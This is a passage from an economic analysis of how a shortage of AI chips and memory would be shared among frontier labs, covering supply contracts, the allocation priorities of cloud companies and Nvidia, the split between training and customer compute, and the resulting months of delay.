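Actual resale falls well short of this, especially for memory. Nvidia can't easily use a stack of HBM that another designer has ordered, because the stack would first have to pass qualification for Nvidia's own chips. Computing time is much easier to resell, as the subletting of clusters and SpaceX's rental of Colossus 1 have shown. A lab short of chips is therefore more likely to get capacity through another company's cloud contract than through another designer's memory contract. Direct competitors may still refuse to sell, and there are no public figures on how much contracted capacity changes hands.

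Renegotiation is the other way for price to influence who gets supply. Samsung's agreements run for five years, and each year the two sides can agree to add another, so a customer can regularly offer an extension in return for more supply now. That offer may not be enough to get it, however. Samsung said in October that existing customers were asking for extra volume within their current terms and that it had little room to provide it, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중"*. SK Hynix's customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply.

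Buyers also compete before a shortage by offering longer terms and bigger deposits. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have reportedly asked Samsung for ten-year contracts (Shaik, 2026, *Chinese tech giants seek 10-year memory chip contracts with Samsung*). A deposit adds to the price a buyer effectively pays. If Micron pays no interest on its $18 billion in cash deposits and its customers could borrow at 8%, the deposits cost them about $1.4 billion a year. Google can afford such deposits more easily than a start-up can, and a university can't afford them.

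Rich companies therefore still have an advantage in a market full of contracts, but they have to use it early. A lab that raises $20 billion after a memory plant burns down can bid in the small open market, sublet capacity from a willing holder, or wait for the next round of contracts. With the same money a year earlier, it could have become one of the customers that sellers have to supply first.

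## How cloud companies and chip sellers decide who gets chips

Most leading labs get their chips from a company that has other uses for them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use what their parent companies allocate to them.

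The elasticity model counts chips that a cloud company installs for a lab as the lab's own purchases. This is reasonable if the cloud company passes on the lab's bid. But the cloud company may value another use of the chips more, or may not want to depend on one customer. In either case, its bid for chips doesn't reflect what the lab is willing to pay.

### Microsoft serves itself first

On Microsoft's October 2025 earnings call, chief financial officer Amy Hood said the company first served its own products, such as its Copilot assistants and the coding site GitHub. It also gave priority to its research and product teams, so its cloud business, Azure, bore most of the shortage. She gave the same order on the January 2026 call, with Azure getting what was left. Azure's revenue grew 39% in the quarter reported on that call, and Hood said it would have grown more than 40% if Azure had received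 every GPU that came online in the previous six months.

By that measure, Azure gave up at least 0.7% of its revenue, and possibly much more, since Hood gave only a lower limit. In July, Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that follows Microsoft, found that the company had given no new figure for how it splits capacity between its own products and its biggest Azure customers.

This order works against OpenAI, one of those customers, without helping another frontier lab. Microsoft trains its own models, but according to its *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), it aims to match leading models three to six months after their release, at a fraction of the training cost.

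Some of Azure's remaining chips run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers through its Foundry service. Epoch AI notes that a lab may lack operational control of such machines, and so be unable to switch them to research. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts. Azure could therefore run far more of OpenAI's models without giving OpenAI any more compute for research.

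Microsoft also avoids relying too heavily on a few large buyers. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October 2025 that the company turned down demand that was too concentrated in one customer, location or type of hardware. Microsoft said on its July 2026 call that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier model companies. In October 2026, Nadella said Microsoft might sell capacity to large buyers if the price was right, and would otherwise wait for a broader set of customers.

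If, for example, ordinary customers pay $4 an hour for an accelerator and Microsoft counts the risk of depending on one big customer as a cost of $1 an hour, a lab has to offer more than $5. SpaceX instead charged big labs less than small renters, but it had machines it could not use well and no cloud business on Microsoft's scale to protect.

### Google and Meta have their own labs

Google's priorities favour its own frontier lab, DeepMind. Google's parent company, Alphabet, expected about half of its machine-learning compute, or slightly more, to go to Google Cloud in 2026. Google Cloud rents machines to outsiders and sells access to DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's work and models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half at the end of 2025, or 46% of the total. Much of this is guesswork, and Epoch AI gives a range of 32% to 67%.

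On the central estimate, outside cloud customers used roughly 32% of Google's compute, and its other products, such as search and advertising, used the remaining 22%. According to AllMind's transcript, Alphabet chief executive Sundar Pichai told analysts in July 2026 that frontier AI development gets compute first, followed by Cloud and products such as Search and YouTube. Within Cloud, Google prioritizes serving its own models over renting out machines.

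If Google had planned to add 100 units of compute in these proportions but received only 80, the way it divided them would depend on how strictly it followed that order.

| | Planned | DeepMind protected, others share the loss | DeepMind and Google's other products protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Google's other products | 22 | 14 | 22 |
| Outside cloud customers | 32 | 20 | 12 |

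Outside customers lose 37% in the middle case and 63% in the last. Anthropic is one of them, so shielding DeepMind could badly hurt Anthropic, except where its contracts prevent this. Google's compute supports the argument that the best-protected lab would be shielded, but offers much less support for extending that argument to the frontier labs as a group.

Google has tried to protect its largest cloud customers from the shortage. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it might rent expensive outside capacity for six months to keep a customer whose business would be profitable over several years. Renting helps Google's customers but leaves less capacity for other buyers. Google is also placing some TPUs in other companies' data centres.

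Keeping chips for DeepMind is also becoming more expensive. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more cash than it generated (Gerut, 2026). Alphabet's finance chief said in February that most of the year's capital spending would go towards compute for DeepMind and cloud customers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). When there aren't enough chips for both, Google can't rent out the chips DeepMind keeps at a high price.

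Meta has no large cloud business, so it mostly has to choose between using chips for frontier models and using them for its recommender systems. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier lab accounts for 52% of Meta's running compute, with a range of 33% to 81%. In early 2025, Meta expected most of that year's capital spending to support its core business. Later that year, it hired many leading researchers, and Mark Zuckerberg promised its new lab "industry-leading levels of compute".

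A promise to recruits is weak evidence of what Meta would do in a shortage. Suppose Meta planned to give 52% of its new chips to the lab and 48% to its recommender systems. If supply fell by 20% and the lab still got its full allocation, the recommender systems would get 42% fewer new chips than planned. Meta's advertising brings in more than $200 billion a year, so losing 1% of that revenue to worse recommendations would cost over $2 billion. Meta can afford that, but its managers would need a good reason to accept it.

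### Owning part of a lab

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, has built much of its capacity around the lab. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October 2025 that Amazon was selling AI capacity as fast as it could add it. That doesn't show which customers get capacity first, but Amazon's construction gives a better indication. Epoch AI estimates that the company's Indiana campus, which press reports describe as built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. That is about half of the 1.4 million Amazon had deployed in total by early 2026.

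A cloud company that owns shares in a lab gets some of the value its chips create there. Suppose it could earn $100 million by using a cluster itself, or $90 million by renting it to a lab in which it owns 15%. If the cluster would also make the lab worth $80 million more, the cloud company's share of that gain would be $12 million, bringing the total from renting to $102 million, slightly more than it would earn by using the cluster itself.

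Cloud companies can make large gains from their stakes in AI labs. Microsoft recorded $3.2 billion from its investment in Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. But Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, yet it still served its own products before Azure. Google owns part of Anthropic but still put DeepMind first. A stake probably matters most when the company has no strong use of its own for the chips.

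### When capacity can still move

Cloud companies start data centres years before they buy the accelerators for them. Amy Hood of Microsoft said in July 2026 that the company could choose some of the most expensive components late, because processors have shorter lead times than buildings. She said in 2025 that the equipment is not needed until a customer's contract starts. For the largest sites, the cloud company usually chooses a tenant well before construction ends, but it can more easily reassign smaller clusters that serve models to another customer.

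Once the chips are running, a large customer is hard to displace. Hood said in January that Microsoft's GPU contracts with some of its largest customers covered the chips' entire useful life. New capacity is less certain, even for Microsoft. It rents some GPU capacity from other companies, and deliveries it had expected in late 2026 have been delayed to the first half of 2027.

A cloud company can also free capacity by using its chips more efficiently. Microsoft increased the throughput of its Copilot systems by more than 50% in the quarter to September 2026, so the same work needed a third fewer chips. Copilot's daily users rose by nearly 50% over the same period, which would have used up almost all the saving if each user did as much as before. But Microsoft saved enough across its whole GPU fleet to give Foundry's customers more capacity within the quarter.

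A lab that needs chips during a shortage can therefore ask for a site with no tenant yet, or for machines that a cloud company currently uses for its own products. In either case, the owner decides, and it considers more than the size of the bid.

### Why sellers hold prices down

Nvidia and TSMC could sell everything they make to the highest bidders, but each has reasons not to. TSMC's executives have repeatedly described its pricing as strategic rather than opportunistic. A customer that feels exploited in a shortage may spend the next few years moving to another supplier, and a chip designer that TSMC prices out can't grow into a bigger customer.

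Nvidia's decision is harder because several of its biggest customers design rival chips. Very high prices would give Google, Amazon and Microsoft more reason to rely on their own accelerators. Selling only to the highest bidders could also leave Nvidia dependent on a few buyers who could later demand discounts. It may prefer to sell some chips to smaller cloud companies to keep them in business, even if a hyperscaler would pay more.

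Persistent shortfalls suggest that prices have stayed below the market-clearing level. If TSMC charged enough to bring demand down to its packaging capacity, the shortfall TrendForce described would largely disappear, and buyers would have far less reason to inflate their orders.

When a seller holds its price down, labs may do better or worse than they would in an open market. In the first worked case of the elasticity model, supply fell from 100 units to 80, and the price had to rise by 28% to clear the market. If the seller raises it by only 10%, the labs, which normally buy 30 units, want 29.2 and the other buyers want 62.4. Together they want 11.6 more units than the seller has.

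| How the seller divides 80 units | Labs' loss | Other buyers' loss | Labs' pass-through ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rises 28% and clears the market | 7% | 26% | 0.36 |
| Price rises 10%, all orders cut by the same percentage | 15% | 22% | 0.76 |
| Price rises 10%, labs' orders filled first | 3% | 27% | 0.14 |

Rental prices for chips can rise even when the seller holds down the purchase price. A cloud company that buys a scarce GPU at Nvidia's usual price can charge a customer the full market rate and keep the difference. Labs that could not bid for the chips can then bid to rent them. If the cloud company wants the GPU for its own products, this bidding may never happen.

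### The H100 shortage of 2023

During the 2023 shortage, access to H100s depended heavily on Nvidia's choices. The market researcher Omdia estimated that Meta and Microsoft each received about 150,000 H100s that year, Google, Amazon and Oracle about 50,000 each, and CoreWeave, then a small cloud company, about 40,000.

CoreWeave's allocation is hard to explain by wealth. Amazon could easily have outbid it, but Nvidia had invested in CoreWeave that April, and CoreWeave, unlike Amazon, did not design competing chips. The allocation also helped CoreWeave raise some of the money that later made it a strong bidder. In August it borrowed $2.3 billion, using its Nvidia chips as collateral.

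Strategy was probably only one of the reasons. Google needed fewer H100s because it had TPUs, and some buyers had nowhere to put more chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate fairly and to avoid sending chips to data centres that were not ready. That rule is sensible because it keeps chips from sitting idle, but it favours companies that already have buildings and power. Larry Ellison of Oracle later said that he and Elon Musk had begged Huang over dinner to sell them more chips.

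The best way for a lab to get H100s was through a well-supplied partner, as OpenAI did with Microsoft. Inflection AI, a start-up, raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s with CoreWeave. Within a year, most of Inflection's staff had joined Microsoft. Nvidia's support could get a young lab many chips, but the labs that received them were not necessarily the ones that would lead the field in 2026.

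### Nvidia's purchases in 2025 and 2026

There is less public evidence about which customers Nvidia put first in 2025 and 2026 than about how it secured parts for its customers as a group. Its accounts for October 2025 listed $50.3 billion in commitments for inventory, supply and manufacturing capacity, up 63% in three months. Such commitments make a shortage less likely to affect Nvidia's customers but can worsen it for everyone else.

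Suppose TSMC plans to package 100 units, with 60 reserved by Nvidia and 40 intended for other designers, but a fault cuts output by 20. If TSMC fills Nvidia's reservation in full, the other designers lose half of their supply. If it cuts every order by the same proportion, each customer loses 20%. A lab that uses only Nvidia chips would do much better in the first case, and a lab that uses TPUs would do much worse, although neither took part in the decision.

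Nvidia also knows something about who ultimately uses its chips. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia said that one "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this was very likely OpenAI. Nvidia could in principle favour the cloud companies that serve a particular lab, though the report does not show that it did.

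Nvidia has an interest in where labs run their models. In November 2025, it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of Azure capacity running on Nvidia chips. Anthropic relied heavily on Amazon's and Google's chips at the time, so the deal gave Nvidia a larger role at a lab that could otherwise have grown without it.

### Exposure to different chips

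The leading labs do not all use the same accelerators, so a fault that affects one supplier can miss some of them entirely.

| Lab | Main accelerators, end of 2025 | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly Nvidia | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | About half Trainium2 by power use, the rest Nvidia and TPU | Amazon, Google |
| Google DeepMind | Mostly TPU, some Nvidia | Google |
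| Meta Superintelligence Labs | About 80% Nvidia, 20% AMD | Meta |
| xAI | Nvidia | xAI |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, or about 65%. If Nvidia makes the same share of new chips and loses 30% of its output, world output falls by about 20%. Before any bidding, a lab that buys only Nvidia chips loses 30% of its new supply, a pass-through ratio of 1.5 (30% divided by 20%). A lab that gets half of its compute from Nvidia loses 15%, and Google, whose fleet is about a quarter Nvidia, loses about 7.5%.

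The same specialisation makes Google vulnerable to disruptions in its own supply. Its TPUs made up about 19% of all compute sold through the end of 2025. If TPU production stopped for a year, world output would fall by about the same percentage, but Google would lose three quarters of its planned additions, so its pass-through ratio would be about 4 before it bought any replacements.

Real faults will often fall between these cases. SK Hynix has been Nvidia's main HBM supplier, so a fire at one of its plants would probably hurt Nvidia's customers first. A problem limited to CoWoS-L, the packaging that Blackwell needs, would not affect chips with older packaging. But TSMC makes and packages most of these accelerators, so an earthquake that damaged many of its plants could affect every lab in the table.

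After a fault at one supplier, labs will try to rent the chips that are still available. Anthropic already runs its models on Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium, so it can look for capacity on all three. A lab that has used only one kind must first adapt and test its software for another. That work could take up much of a brief shortage, and the lab's money is less useful until it is finished.

A lab's parent company can also pay less by using its own chips. Google avoids Nvidia's profit margin and any cloud company's margin, and SemiAnalysis estimates that owning and running Google's newest TPU costs 44% less per hour than Nvidia's comparable GB200. Google can also avoid a scarcity premium that Nvidia charges, but it still has to buy HBM and packaging, so it can't avoid one that memory makers charge.

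### Which labs gain protection

Google DeepMind is the best protected from a general shortage, because its parent owns the machines and gives frontier development priority in using them. If the supply of all chips fell by 20%, DeepMind's ratio could be close to zero as long as Google's other products and cloud customers had enough chips left to give up. A fault that affected only TPUs would be more dangerous, though Google could shift Nvidia chips from its cloud business to DeepMind.

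Meta's lab could have similar protection if Meta were willing to give its advertising systems a smaller share of its chips, but Meta depends mostly on Nvidia for supply. xAI owns its main data centres, so it has less need to persuade another company for capacity. But it has rented much of its own capacity to other companies, which limits how much it can take back quickly.

Anthropic benefits from using three kinds of chip and from Amazon's interest in its success, but it ranks behind DeepMind at Google and needs new capacity quickly. OpenAI's access to machines already running under long contracts is more secure than its access to the new ones it needs to grow. It has been less diversified than Anthropic, and Microsoft's priorities put it at a disadvantage. Its newer agreements with Google and Amazon, reported by Epoch AI, make it less dependent on Microsoft, but both companies also have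 other labs to supply.

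## How labs divide compute between training and customers

A lab has to divide its chips between developing new models and running existing ones for customers. In a shortage, this choice may affect the lab's largest training run more than chip prices do, because the run needs only a small part of the compute that a leading lab already has.

### Final runs are a small part of research

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and other research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) examines whether this was unusual by looking at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in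 January 2026.

| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, they estimated the cost of each final run as

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

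where peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 and, for most training, a utilisation of 15% to 35%. Companies pay for research months before a model comes out, so they compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

MiniMax's share is the least certain because one video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of the company's estimated training cost and could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending leaves out research on machines it owns.

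These are shares of spending, not of operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix failed jobs or prepare the next test, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending. In a shortage, though, a lab has to ration chip-hours, and spending reflects those better than operations do.

OpenAI is the only frontier lab of the three, and its figure is for 2024. Epoch AI estimates that research took more than half of OpenAI's compute that year and about half in 2025. If final training runs still took a tenth of research compute in 2025, they would have used about 5% of its total compute. Suppose a similar lab planned to use 100 units of compute but got only 90.

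| | Planned | Equal cuts | Final runs and customers protected | All research protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Other research | 45 | 40.5 | 35 | 45 |
| Customers | 50 | 45 | 50 | 40 |

Keeping the final runs at full size takes only half a unit more from the lab's other work than equal cuts would, and the lab doesn't have to outbid anyone to get it. Even a lab that lost half of its compute could choose to give its final runs the full five units.

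The 5% is an average over a year. A lab that does all of its final training in three months needs 20% of its compute during those months, so it has to free much more at once.

### Three days of computing

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates have typically been too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point, and that some of the models used far less than 10²⁶.

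An H100 can do about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilisation, a million H100-equivalents would need

10²⁶ / (10⁶ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 253,000 seconds

or about three days. A run of this size would therefore take less than 1% of what either OpenAI's or Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 could do in a year.

Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, and the exceptions could well be the largest. In backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion of the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's bigger Mythos and Fable models could have used more. Nesov had previously estimated that the initial training of the mid-sized Opus 4 models used about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute, and has now halved that estimate. Nesov considers 3 × 10²⁶ operations possible for Fable 5.0 and guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a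 run that Anthropic has delayed to January 2027.

| Size of run | Time on a million H100e | H100e needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 3 days | 33,000 |
| 3 × 10²⁶ operations | 9 days | 98,000 |
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations | 44 days | 488,000 |

These times assume 40% utilisation. The smallest run is easy to protect, but the largest would take almost half of a million-chip fleet for three months, and the lab would have to do much less research or cut back on serving customers. If its fleet had grown to four million H100e by then, the same run would need 12% of it. A shortage that slows fleet growth is therefore a much bigger problem for a lab planning a 15-fold increase in the size of its runs than for one repeating an earlier run.

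### Chips that cannot easily change jobs

No lab can use its whole fleet as one machine, as the three-day figure would require. In the main stage of a final run, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so they need fast connections and, in practice, usually have to be of one type. Anthropic's fleet, for example, mixes chip types and is spread over several companies' sites. If the largest suitable cluster has 100,000 H100e, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 29 days, however many other chips the lab has.

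A lab may have to move customers to other machines before it can free a suitable cluster. It can do this if it controls both sites and has already adapted its models to the chips at the site customers are moving to. Moving customers won't help a lab that has designed its next run for a new data centre whose chips are late. Ten clusters of 20,000 older chips are a poor replacement for that data centre, even if they add up to the same computing power.

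Reinforcement learning (RL) makes the calculation less favourable. In this second stage of training, the model attempts tasks and learns from how well it does, and this has become an important source of progress. According to Kaplan's data, as summarised in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after the first stage, pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than its reasoning model o3 after pretraining but scored 137 on the index, against 149 for o3. Anthropic tested the models under differing conditions, so small gaps mean little, but a lab that protected pretraining and cut RL could end up with a worse model.

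RL uses chips less efficiently because the model has to generate a lot of text, which depends more on memory than on arithmetic. For each new token, the chips have to read the model's weights from HBM again. Sevilla's example is a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Reading the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds, while the arithmetic needed to give 100 users their next token takes less than a tenth of that time, so the processors are idle for most of it.

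A million H100e would take about 23 days, instead of three, to perform 10²⁶ operations at 5% utilisation, which is plausible for RL. If half of the operations were RL at 5% and half were pretraining at 40%, the run would take 13 days. According to the backslashN post, McCandlish confirmed that Anthropic's figure includes RL, so a Claude model of this size probably takes longer than three days to train, though still far less than a year.

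A memory shortage could hurt RL more than pretraining. If chip designers put smaller memory stacks on each accelerator, the new chips may do as much arithmetic as before but generate less text. A lab could use them for pretraining and keep those with more memory for RL, but it would also need the high-memory chips to serve customers. However, separate clusters can generate RL attempts in parallel, so RL depends less than pretraining on one large site.

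### Customers compete for the same chips

Labs can't serve customers with chips they are using for training, and customers' payments cover much of the cost of compute. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*. If half of that compute served customers, as half of OpenAI's did in 2025, each dollar spent on serving them brought in about $3.60.

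On that assumption, we can estimate the sales lost to a final training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation uses about 70 million H100-hours, worth $210 million at $3 an hour. Using those hours to serve customers would bring in about $770 million, or just under 5% of Anthropic's revenue for the half-year. The true loss would be smaller, because the next customer usually pays less than the average one and some of the chips would be hard to switch from training.

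A lab can accept losing 5% of six months' sales to the final training run if it gets a better model to sell for the next six months. The rest of its research displaces far more sales. If Anthropic used half its compute for research and half for customers, giving customers the research half would roughly double sales, provided there was enough demand. When customers want more capacity than the lab has, it can therefore gain much more by cutting experiments than by cutting the final run.

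Demand on that scale is harder to establish. Sevilla estimated how many tokens a second the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. There were about 3.4 million of these chips, making up roughly 40% of the world's computing power. Their output depends heavily on how much text the model has to process before answering.

| Text read per request | Typical use | Capacity, output tokens per second |
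|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | General questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | Coding agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | Long agent sessions | 500 million |

Sevilla estimated that demand at current prices is between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and is growing about tenfold a year, while capacity grows about 3.4-fold. The demand range comes partly from reports of heavy AI use at Apple and Meta, scaled up to all software engineers who use AI daily. The growth rate for demand comes from Google's token counts and an estimate for all providers.

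If capacity starts at 6 billion tokens a second, demand would overtake it in less than five months starting from 4 billion, or in more than three years starting from 200 million. The capacity estimate assigns all of the Blackwell chips to inference. If labs kept half for research, capacity for coding agents would drop to 3 billion tokens a second, already below the high estimate of demand. However, the estimate leaves out the other 60% of the world's computing power, some of which also serves customers.

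How labs treat their customers is better evidence of scarcity than the token counts. Anthropic has reduced usage quotas during peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times, which a company with spare chips would have no reason to do. This kind of rationing can also free compute for training. Suppose customers need 60 units of compute at the busiest hour and 30 at night. The lab can use the 30 spare units for experiments overnight, but not for a long final run, which can't stop every morning. If customers move enough work to the night to lower the peak to 50, the lab gains ten units it can use around the clock.

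A lab can also serve as many people with fewer chips by moving some users to smaller models. If a third of its tokens came from a model that needed one fifth as much compute per token, it would save 27% of its inference compute. In the earlier example, protecting all research required a 20% cut in the compute used for customers, which this saving would more than cover. Sevilla expects that in a compute crunch, labs will move everyday users to cheaper models and reserve the largest ones for work such as coding, where customers pay more.

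Sevilla also expected prices for the largest models to rise. But by Parekh's figures, Anthropic's token prices roughly halved in the autumn while B200 rental prices rose. Evidently, more efficient models and competition between labs can lower token prices for a time even when chips are scarce. When token prices fall faster than efficiency improves, a lab earns less from each chip serving customers, so research becomes a better use for that chip.

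### The value of the last chip

A lab gets the most from its compute when the last chip used for research is worth as much as the last chip used for customers. If the last customer chip were worth more, the lab could gain by moving a research chip over. Suppose the lab has K chips and uses R of them for research. It should choose R so that

V′(R) = W′(K − R)

where V′ is the value of one more chip in research and W′ is the value of one more chip serving customers. In a shortage K falls, and the last chip becomes more valuable in both uses.

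A lab divides its compute like a small market. The value of the last chip acts as an internal price, and each use shrinks according to how sensitive it is to that price, as buyers' purchases did in the elasticity model. An illustrative lab normally uses 5% of its chips for final training runs, 45% for other research and 50% for customers, and is now 10% short of compute.

| | Lab that favours research | Lab that favours customers |
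|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of final runs, other research and customers | 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2 | 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 |
| Rise in internal price | 10% | 14% |
| Loss for final runs | 3% | 14% |
| Loss for other research | 8% | 11% |
| Loss for customers | 12% | 8% |

Final training runs are equally small in both labs, but one lab protects them and the other cuts them by a larger proportion than its overall shortage. Protecting a small run in full takes few chips, but those chips may still be more useful elsewhere.

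A lab has a reason to trim a training run, because models tend to improve with the logarithm of training compute and the last 10% of a run adds much less than the first 10%. If the value of a run also rises with the logarithm of its compute C, one more chip is worth an amount proportional to 1/C, so the price elasticity of the lab's demand for training compute is 1. The lab would then make the run about 10% smaller if the internal price of compute rose by 10%.

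Labs are probably less flexible than this in a brief shortage. They choose the size of a model and its training data to suit the compute they plan to use, often after months of experiments, and changing the plan late wastes some of that work. A final run also produces a model that every customer can use, whereas another experiment may produce nothing useful. In a longer shortage, a lab has time to plan a smaller run from the start, so the case for trimming gets stronger.

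When chips are scarce, several things can shift a lab's compute towards customers by making the last chip that serves them more valuable. If every lab is short of chips, customers can't easily go to a rival, so they will pay more for the available tokens and each chip serving them earns more. If only one lab is short, its customers can leave, and it may lose their business for years. The lab may also have promised capacity to large companies under contract.

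The split also depends on what it costs a lab to raise money, because research pays off later. Suppose a chip-hour earns $4 now from customers or $6 in a year from research. A lab that can raise money at 20% a year values the research at $5 today and should do it. If investors demand 60%, the research is worth only $3.75, and the lab should serve customers instead. A lab could protect its research early in a shortage and start cutting it when outside money becomes expensive, even if the supply of chips doesn't change.

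Competition gives labs a reason to favour training. A lab that cuts its research while a rival continues may lose customers as soon as the rival releases a better model. If Google protects DeepMind from a shortage, Anthropic and OpenAI have more reason to protect their own training, even if that reduces current sales.

### What labs have revealed about their priorities

Google has ranked its priorities most clearly, putting frontier development first. OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have made a similarly explicit promise about their final training runs, so outsiders have to infer their priorities from how they use their chips.

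OpenAI shifted compute towards inference between 2024 and 2025, but its fleet also grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, so research could lose share and still gain compute. If research had fallen from 70% of the fleet to 50%, it would have ended the year with 3.2 times as much compute as it started with. Had the fleet only doubled, the same change in shares would have left research with 1.4 times as much. A lab whose compute is growing quickly can favour its customers without taking compute away from researchers, so OpenAI's choices in 2025 are weak evidence of what it would do if growth slowed sharply.

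Anthropic published some internal figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One of the paper's three measures is how the company allocates compute, which Anthropic considers one of the easiest inputs to AI research to verify (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and research driven by AI used about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*).

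Both figures are shares of research compute, so outsiders can't use them to work out how Anthropic divides its chips between research and customers, or how much a final run takes. A single week would be a poor guide to final runs anyway, because a lab might do one in that week and none in the next month. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also warns that the 6% doesn't measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. Ending all safety work would free only 6% of research compute, so a lab would gain little by cutting it in a shortage.

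The 12% for AI-driven research points to a growing third use of chips. AI agents that write code and run experiments for a lab also need inference, but no customer pays for it. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If this continues, the lab will have to divide its chips among agents that design experiments, the experiments themselves, and customers.

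Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a fuller disclosure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Labs would publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much compute goes to customers, safeguards, research that makes models more capable and other research, and how much sits idle. An outside auditor would check the figures. Labs would count customer traffic that they later train on separately, because it serves both customers and training. Dean and Larsen aim to slow AI development by moving chips from research to customers, but the same records from before and during a chip shortage would also show which uses of compute each lab had protected.

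Even with such records, a forecaster would need to know why a lab had moved its chips. Anthropic chose to delay the large run that Nesov expects in January 2027, as part of chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow frontier development. The delay came while chips were scarce, so anyone looking only at release dates and chip supply could easily blame the shortage.

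## What a partial shock means in months of delay

A lab that ends a year short of compute still reaches its planned level, but later. How much later depends on the size of the gap and on how fast the lab's compute is growing. If a stock of compute multiplies by g every year, then

delay in months = 12 × ln(planned stock / actual stock) / ln g

### From lost chips to lost time

In the opening example, a one-year 20% cut in new chips leaves the world's stock of compute at 260 units instead of letting it triple from 100 to 300. It is therefore behind by

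12 × ln(300 / 260) / ln 3 = 12 × 0.143 / 1.099 ≈ 1.6 months

A lab that had planned to quadruple its compute and bears the full 20% cut ends the year with 340 units instead of 400:

12 × ln(400 / 340) / ln 4 = 12 × 0.163 / 1.386 ≈ 1.4 months

The lab is 15% short of its planned stock and the world is 13% short, but the lab's stock grows faster, so it needs less time to close the gap. If the lab can outbid other buyers and loses only 6.5% of its new chips, as in the first case of the elasticity model, it ends with 380.5 units and is 0.4 months behind, or about 13 days.

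| Lab's loss of new chips | Case | Stock at year end | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | Labs normally buy 30% of supply | 380.5 | 0.4 months |
| 12.5% | Labs normally buy 80% of supply | 362.5 | 0.9 months |
| 20% | Every buyer takes the same cut | 340 | 1.4 months |
| 30% | Lab depends entirely on Nvidia, which has the fault | 310 | 2.2 months |

Bidding therefore saves this lab about a month. A forecaster who took 20% off the lab's whole stock, instead of only its new chips, would predict a delay of 1.9 months, more than four times the 0.4 months in the first row.

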